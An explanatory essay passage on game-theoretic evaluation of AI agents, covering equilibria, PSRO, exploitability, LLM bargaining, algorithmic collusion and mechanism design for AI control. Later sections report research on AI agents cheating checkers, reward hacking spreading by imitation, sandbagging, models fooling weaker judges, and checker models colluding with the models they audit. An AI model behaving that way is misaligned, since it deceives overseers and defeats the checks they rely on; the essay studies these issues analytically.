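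Tables grow quickly with the number of players. With 12 policies and interchangeable players, a two-player game has 78 combinations, but a ten-player game has 352,716. To test whether one combination is an equilibrium, however, the analyst only has to run it and the combinations in which one player switches policy. Analysts also approximate large markets with small ones. Wellman and colleagues cite a study of financial markets with up to 216 traders that used tables for only four or six players.

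The number of players can still change which strategies are in equilibrium. In one of the survey's examples, bidders compete in a series of auctions, and each always offers the same fraction (30%, 50% or 70%) of what the next item would add to its winnings. With three bidders, the only equilibrium is for everyone to offer 30%. Each then earns 51.5, and a bidder who switched to 50% would earn 44.2. With five bidders, this is no longer an equilibrium, because each earns 37.6 when all offer 30%, but one who switched to 50% would earn 39.2.

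### A new policy can overturn the solution

Now suppose an engineer writes a third negotiating policy, Adaptive, which earns 6 against Soft and 3 against Firm. Against the even mix of Soft and Firm it averages 4.5, so a company can gain 0.5 by abandoning the old equilibrium. The larger table is:

| | Against Soft | Against Firm | Against Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Firm | 8 | 0 | 3 |
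| Adaptive | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Adaptive is the best response to itself, so everyone using it is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. Soft does as well as Adaptive only against an opponent who always uses Soft, and Firm does better than both against that opponent, so Soft is never a best response. Once Soft is ruled out, Adaptive does better than Firm against either remaining strategy.

Researchers who study empirical games call the gain from switching "regret". This differs from the regret of a learning agent, which is measured over many past rounds. Adding policies to a table can never reduce the regret of a given combination, because a player who can already gain by switching keeps that option. The regret in a table is therefore only a lower limit on what a player could gain if it could choose any policy.

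Analysts also use regret to rank policies. They measure how much less each policy earns than the equilibrium strategy when everyone else plays the equilibrium. If the other company uses Adaptive, Soft falls short by 1 and Firm by 2. In the smaller table, neither fell short because both earned 4 against the even mix. So a ranking also depends on which policies the analyst included.

### How accurate must the payoffs be?

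Negotiations involve chance, so each payoff in the table is an average with some error. If the payoffs of single negotiations have a standard deviation of 3, each average has a standard error of 0.3 after 100 negotiations per pairing. If the errors are independent, Adaptive's gain of 0.5 over the even mix has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could be luck. After 400 negotiations per pairing, the gain's standard error falls to about 0.13, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

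Errors can also create false equilibria. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and estimated each one using between 100 and 1,000 runs per combination of strategies. With 100 runs, many of the apparent equilibria were false, and further runs steadily eliminated them.

If every payoff in the table is within $e$ of its true value, every regret is within $2e$ of its true value, because regret is a difference between two payoffs. Every true equilibrium then appears in the table as at least a $2e$-equilibrium, and every $2e$-equilibrium in the table is at least a $4e$-equilibrium of the true game. To get this accuracy for all $K$ payoffs with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to run each combination

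$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

times, where $c$ is the range of possible payoffs. If single negotiations pay between 0 and 10, then getting all nine payoffs in the larger table within 0.1, with 95% probability, takes about 29,000 negotiations per pairing.

Such guarantees are often far too pessimistic. In a small auction game with 20 runs per combination, a sharper version of this bound guaranteed only that the estimated payoffs were within about 5.6 of the true ones. Wellman and colleagues then used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples at random from the existing results to see how much the answer varies. Over 50 such samples, the regret of the estimated equilibrium averaged 0.24, with a 95% upper limit of 0.72, while its true regret was 0.01.

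Correcting for luck can also reduce the number of runs needed. In a simulated supply-chain contest where a single run took seven hours of processor time, researchers adjusted the results for how strong customer demand had happened to be. This cut the number of runs by up to half.

### Automating the search

An analyst who writes new policies by hand can easily miss one that a player would gain by switching to. The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, automates the search. It finds an equilibrium of the game in the current table, computes each player's best response to it, adds these responses to the table and repeats. It stops when the table already contains the best responses. No player can then gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the solution is an equilibrium of that game too.

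Suppose Soft, Firm and Adaptive are the only possible policies and the method starts with Soft. The best response to Soft is Firm, which earns 8 instead of 6. In the table with only Soft and Firm, the equilibrium is an even mix of the two, and the best response to that mix is Adaptive. In the full table, the equilibrium is for everyone to use Adaptive. The best response to that is also Adaptive, so the method stops.

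Adding policies in a poor order can temporarily make the solutions worse. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four actions in which adding them in numerical order produces solutions with regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. The fourth action is the best response to the first, so the double oracle method would add it second and reach the equilibrium immediately.

Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games. Lanctot and colleagues therefore introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). PSRO trains a neural network with an ordinary single-agent method to do as well as possible against the current solution.

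Lanctot and colleagues also argued that a policy trained only against the current equilibrium may do badly against other policies. One of their remedies is to train it against a mixture that gives every earlier policy some minimum probability. PSRO becomes fictitious play if all earlier policies get equal probability, and simple self-play if only the latest one is used. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which mixture is best for a given game.

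PSRO lacks the double oracle method's clear stopping test. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that training a best response is not guaranteed to produce a good one. If PSRO stops improving, it may have reached an equilibrium, or the training may have failed to find a policy that would earn more against the current ones. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) adds that PSRO's theoretical guarantees don't hold beyond two-player zero-sum games, so they don't cover most negotiations and markets.

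Researchers are still changing both halves of the method. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the match-ups that fill the table as the main use of computing power and tries to do without them. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the new policies as human-readable code.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Analysts can also test a single finished agent this way. They freeze it, train an opponent solely to beat it, and use the opponent's gain to estimate the agent's exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* trains the opponent with a combination of search and reinforcement learning. In small games, its estimates converged to the exact value. In large games, where the exact value is impractical to compute, its opponents learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games.

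A true best response earns at least as much as any opponent the analyst trains, so a weak opponent makes an agent look harder to exploit than it is. If the analyst's search finds only Soft and Firm, the measured gain against the even mix is zero, but it rises to 0.5 if the search also finds Adaptive. The difference can be much larger in practice, as it was for the Diplomacy agent DORA and for the Q-learning sellers that only longer series of price cuts could exploit.

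Luck can make the estimate too high. If an analyst trains 50 opponents and reports the highest score, the opponent that earned it probably had some good luck in the games used to select it. The analyst should therefore test that opponent in new games and report its gain from those.

Papers on large games still often skip this test. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) relied instead on matches against other programs in dou dizhu and no-limit Texas hold'em, and *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did the same in Battleship and hold'em.

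A failed search for weaknesses is more convincing if the same method has found them elsewhere. The analyst can first test the method on a small game with known exploitability, or on an agent with a planted flaw.

### Tables of negotiating and pricing agents

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied the table method to language models in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Their agents negotiated how to divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The table included nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents that followed simple rules. The researchers found the table's equilibria and used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. They then measured the total value the two sides obtained, each agent's regret, and whether either side would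 have preferred the other's share.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and offered the best balance between total value and fairness. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Gradually adding strategic guidance to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes.

Tough's success is a good reason to include crude opponents, because a table of only language models might have missed those weaknesses. The ranking applies only to the agents in the table, and a specially trained opponent might have exploited the OpenAI models too. These models are also old. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 study of more than 30 models, found that more capable agents increase joint gains but also extract more from weaker agents.

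In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) used the method to study sellers that choose between pretrained pricing agents. They grouped the agents by how well each cooperated with its training partners and how well it performed against an opponent playing a best response. A seller's strategy was a choice of group and a rule for how the agent would keep learning in the market. When sellers had equal costs, the paper found at least one equilibrium with collusive prices for each type of agent tested, including Q-learning programs and language models.

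This seems to conflict with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that Q-learning programs were almost never in equilibrium. But they let a seller deviate to any sequence of prices, while Luo and colleagues' sellers could choose only from a limited set of agents and learning rules. Collusion can be an equilibrium within that set even if a well-planned series of price cuts would be profitable.

Luo and colleagues' results show how much the set of strategies matters. Some of their agents used UCB, a method that chooses the price with the highest payoff that still seems plausible given past results. These agents colluded more strongly overall than Q-learning agents. But a Q-learning agent with random starting values was a best response to most UCB strategies, so a seller free to choose either type would often have switched from UCB to Q-learning. Among the Q-learning strategies, unequal costs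 made collusion much weaker.

### When the strategies are prompts

Soft, Firm and Adaptive could be three prompts for the same language model, as in Zhu's LLM-Nash framework, where players choose prompts instead of actions. If each player has a finite list of prompts, this is an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if players may pick their prompts at random. If the only prompts were Soft and Firm, for instance, each company could toss a coin before every negotiation to decide which to use.

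A longer list of prompts can't hurt a player whose opponent's behaviour is fixed, because the player can ignore the additions. Zhu notes that it can hurt in a game, where the opponent may react. Both companies earn 6 if Soft is the only prompt, but if Firm becomes available to both, the symmetric equilibrium is worth only 4 to each.

Zhu illustrates the framework with a game of rock-paper-scissors, but assumes without checking that neither player can gain by changing prompts. Under the example's payoffs, player 2 would gain by switching. So the check is needed even when each player has only two prompts.

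The equilibrium also depends on the model, because a new version may respond differently to the same prompt. After an upgrade, the analyst has to fill in the table again.

### What a claim of equilibrium should state

Anyone who reports that AI agents are in equilibrium should specify which strategies the players could choose from, including the model versions and prompts, what the payoffs measure, and where the payoffs come from. Customers in a simulated market, for example, may behave differently from real ones. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of a small payoff table with those of the full game, so confidence in the connection rests mostly on experiments.

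Anyone who claims that AI systems are in equilibrium should report ε, its margin of error and the scale of the payoffs. A possible gain of 0.5 is important if the equilibrium payoff is 4 but trivial if it is 4,000. They should also state whether the figure is the largest gain or an average. Fan and Farina define exploitability as the average gain over all players, so an exploitability of 0.1 among ten agents could mean that one of them can gain 1 and the others nothing.

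The strength of the search matters just as much. For the negotiating agents, researchers could usefully report that, on a named model version, everyone using Adaptive is an equilibrium among the three policies, based on profits in 400 negotiations per pairing. They could add that the best of 20 opponents, each trained for a million negotiations, gained 0.2 against Adaptive, with a margin of error of 0.1. Readers would then know that ε is probably at least 0.1 once other policies are allowed, and how hard the researchers had tried to find a larger gain.

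## Is a stable outcome a safe one?

A small ε means that no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy. It doesn't show that the agents are doing well, or that their behaviour is good for anyone else. An outcome can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

### Good for whom?

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is stable but worse for both players than mutual cooperation. It may not be worse for outsiders. In Tucker's story, the players are criminals who defect by confessing, which is what the police want.

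A cartel has the opposite problem, because it can be stable and good for both firms. In Yao and colleagues' two-firm market, each firm earns 25 in the equilibrium of a single round, and about 28.1 if both cut output from 5 units to 3.75. A firm that broke this arrangement would earn about 31.6 in that round. If the other firm then produced 5 units in every later round, breaking the arrangement would not pay as long as the discount factor is at least 0.53. The cartel would then be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

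Customers lose about 21.9, while the firms together gain about 6.3. The customers' benefit is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output, and it falls from 50 to about 28.1. Agents can also do this kind of harm without being in equilibrium, as the Q-learning sellers did.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses because each member pursues its own interest. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of strategies could achieve. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999.

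Suppose 100 delivery vans must reach the same depot, and a separate AI agent picks each van's route. The motorway always takes 60 minutes. The shortcut takes 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of vans using it, so it takes 60 minutes if all of them do. No agent can lose by choosing the shortcut, so everyone choosing it is an equilibrium, with a total travel time of 6,000 minutes. If half the vans took the motorway, the other half would arrive in 30 minutes, and the total would be 50 × 60 + 50 × 30 = 4,500 minutes, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two totals, 6,000/4,500, or about 1.33.

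The even split isn't stable, because a van on the motorway could save 29.4 minutes by switching. Its agent would ignore the 0.6 minutes this adds to each of the other 50 journeys. If the shortcut had a toll that each agent valued at 30 minutes, the even split would be an equilibrium. The vans would be no better off unless they got the toll money back, since journey time plus any toll would be equivalent to 60 minutes on either route.

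The ratio also depends on whose costs the analyst counts. If the shortcut runs through a village, counting the villagers' costs could change which split is best. In the two-firm market, an analyst who counted only the firms would conclude that competition is wasteful and the cartel efficient.

### When agents change strategy together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several might gain by changing together. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing strategies together. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation, and in every other outcome some player would gain by defecting alone. A later and weaker condition, coalition-proof equilibrium, rules out only group changes that the members would then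 stick to. Mutual defection meets this condition, since either player would break an agreement to cooperate.

Changes that models make together matter for safety because some plans for controlling AI rely on one model to check another's work. Honest work and honest checking may be an equilibrium even if both models would gain by switching together to an arrangement where the checker lets bad work through. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists preventing such collusion as an open problem and asks what "independent" should mean when a plan requires independent models. Copies of one model are a doubtful choice because whatever leads one copy to cheat may lead the other to approve the work.

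### How often do models miss the best joint outcome?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, most of them from 2025, on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a database of AI risks and gave each the structure of one of six games. One of these games is Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way, but the worst outcome is for both to stand firm. Each model played against itself, and the researchers counted how often its two copies reached the highest total payoff.

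| Game | Stories | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models missed the best outcome in 39% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 reached it most often (87%) and Qwen3 30B least often (33%). The range was wider in the prisoner's dilemma, from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

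The wording had a large effect on the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, models played the equilibrium more often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and reached the best joint outcome less often. When they removed the prisoner's dilemma story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. Experiments with bare payoff tables may therefore make some models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic setting.

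The score behind the 39% adds up only the two players' payoffs, so it does not measure harm to the public. Successful collusion between two firms would count as a success. The score also counts two hare hunters as a failure, although they are in equilibrium and need not harm anyone outside the game. Models probably score higher when they play against themselves, since scores were 6 points lower on average when different models met.

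### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, one agent found a way to make an automatic checker accept false proofs, and others copied it from a shared library. The agents had been told not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24% of the agents resisted, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but tbreak reports that they had no way to stop the cheats. It is hard to tell from such incidents how strongly the behaviour spreads. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in one case the agents who found the others' exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

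*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code written just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

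If an agent wants only to have its work accepted, cheating is its best choice whatever its teammates do, because honest work always fails. If equilibrium explained the behaviour, agents should cheat from the start, with or without an example to follow, but only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Incentives still seem to matter, because agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. But that sentence can also be read as permission, which is how Vaid interprets it.

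Imitation fits the other results better. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, even though a teammate's success did not change their own payoff. Agents also copied cheats that had earned nothing. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where they could not see whether a submission had been accepted, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

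Agents may imitate partly because they learn from the example how to pass the test. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no named source, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. But approval also matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the same code was shown with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Shared training can't explain why the same model behaved differently from one condition to the next, because its weights never changed. It may explain why so many agents reacted alike, and why some models are more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every task or every Claude model. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An experiment that mixed models from several developers in one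 network would show more clearly how much shared training matters.

Imitation, strengthened by signs of approval, therefore best explains the spread. The result can still be an equilibrium, since an agent that wants acceptance gains nothing by being the only honest one. But making cheating unprofitable may not stop it if agents can still see the cheats. Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came early. When the cheat was unlabelled, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

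### Making cooperation an equilibrium

When agents do respond to payoffs, a designer can choose rules that make the wanted behaviour an equilibrium. Economists call this mechanism design. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a defector pays a penalty with an expected value of $f$. A player's payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − $f$ | 1 − $f$ |

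Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a defector once the penalty $f$ reaches 1, and against a cooperator once it reaches 2. Cooperation is therefore a best response to either move when $f$ is at least 2, and the only best response when $f$ is above 2. If the designer catches a quarter of defections, the fine has to be at least 8 for the expected penalty to reach 2.

When the penalty $f$ is between 1 and 2, the game becomes Chicken, and each player wants to do the opposite of the other. It has two pure equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector, and a mixed one in which each player cooperates with probability $f - 1$. At $f = 1.5$, a lone defector gets 3.5 and its partner gets 0, which is less than the 1 that both would get without a penalty. A penalty that is too small can therefore leave one player worse off than no penalty.

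Cobben and colleagues found that mechanisms that improve joint outcomes on average can backfire in Chicken. They added descriptions of five mechanisms to their stories: messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties, side payments, and a trusted mediator who recommends actions. All five raised the average rate of best joint outcomes. The mediator raised it from 62% to 93%, but contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, however, contracts raised the rate at which both players stood firm from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models that expected the other player to give way often stood firm, which is the best response if the other player does give way but disastrous if both stand firm. The mechanisms existed only as text in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could enforce them.

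Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, also argue for mediators. They treat the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and show that the game's equilibria can be collectively harmful.

### Mechanism design for AI models

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a designer who knows neither a model's goals nor its abilities. They assume that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one. The designer therefore needs rules under which the model does best by revealing its abilities and goals and then acting as instructed.

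One application is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. In a simple case where more capable models have goals closer to the user's, the designer can do as well as if they knew each model's abilities and goals. If more capable models have goals further from the user's, testing doesn't help, and the designer's best option is to give every model the same permissions.

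Another application uses one agent's report to check another's. Suppose that a situation is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, both of two agents see a high signal. If it is bad, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal instead. The user wants both agents to act boldly in a good situation and cautiously in a bad one, but the agents always prefer to act boldly. The designer asks for their signals and scores each report by how well it predicts the other agent's:

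| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Report high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Report low | 1 | −1 |

An agent with a high signal assigns probability 2/3 to the other agent also having one. If the other reports honestly, the first agent's expected payoff is 5/9 from reporting high and 1/3 from reporting low. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high, so it gets 1 from reporting low and 7/9 from reporting high. The designer also cancels the agents' preference for bold action and sets a penalty large enough to deter disobedience. It is then an equilibrium for both agents to report honestly and obey, and the user always gets the right actions.

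But the same scores allow a useless equilibrium, in which one agent always reports high and the other always reports low. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the first would drop from 1/9 to −1 and the second from 1 to 7/9. The two agents could also agree always to report high. Each would then score 7/9, more than the average of 2/3 from honest reporting, and both would act boldly every time. Either could gain by breaking this agreement, but agents that can bind themselves, or copies that always act alike, might keep it. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to design rules that remain good in every equilibrium. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends their approach to agents that act repeatedly, whose behaviour today can change the rules they face tomorrow.

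AI models may not respond to such incentives. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push* (2026), Helen Qu of the Flatiron Institute questions the assumption that they will. Stephen Morris replies that models are "just algorithms at work" but that treating them as rational can still help to predict and control them. That is a fair defence if the predictions are right. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they preferred, which is a reason to test each mechanism on the models it will govern.

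The same article describes a proposal by Elad Hazan of Princeton in which models take turns to solve problems and audit each other. Solvers receive a penalty if an auditor catches them cheating, and auditors receive one if they miss cheating. Hazan acknowledges that solvers and auditors could collude, and suggests rewarding auditors well and auditing them too.

### Penalising harm during training

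A developer can also put penalties into an agent's training reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, point out that a cartel can be a Nash equilibrium, so training agents to reach equilibrium isn't enough. They score a policy π by

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e e(\pi) - \lambda_c c(\pi) - \lambda_x x(\pi),$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected payoff, $e$ is how much hostile opponents gain at its expense, $c$ is how often it colludes with a willing partner, and $x$ is the harm to others. The weights λ set the importance of each penalty.

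Researchers trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on five kinds of game. The trained models scored better on safety than the originals in four of the five. In a simplified form of poker, none of the test opponents could exploit either model. This doesn't show that the models reached equilibrium, because an opponent trained to beat them might have found a weakness.

It is also unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so a penalty that is the same for every attempt has no effect. If two attempts earn 3 and 5, subtracting 1 from both still leaves the second ahead by 2. Arumugam and colleagues say they solve this problem by calculating the penalty for exploitability separately for each attempt. But their pseudocode subtracts the same penalty from every attempt in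 a group, so it would cancel out.

### Will training reach the good equilibrium?

The main objection to these proposals is that training may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a version of the stag hunt. Learners reached the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points, and the better one only when they started close to it.

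One answer is to promise payments that make the wanted action best for each player whatever the others do. In the stag hunt used earlier, a mediator could promise 3.1 to anyone who hunts the stag alone. Hunting the stag then yields 4 if the other player joins in and 3.1 if not, while the alternative yields 3 either way. If both players hunt the stag, the mediator pays nothing.

Learners with low regret can't ignore an action for long if it is better in every round by at least some fixed amount. Suppose the expected penalty for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is 2.5. Cooperation is then better by at least 0.5 in every round, so each defection adds at least 0.5 to a learner's regret. A learner whose total regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds can't have defected more than 200 times.

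Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer players over an arbitrarily long time, though the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. If a game has several moves and the mediator sees only the moves players actually make, a fixed limit on payments per round can also make steering impossible. The method also requires learners that respond to the payments, so it doesn't settle Qu's doubt about language models.

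In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge's verdict alone set the reward, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training continued. The researchers then added a critic whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed close to its peak for much longer.

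The rules needed adjustment before this worked. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words, although this also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. They expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.
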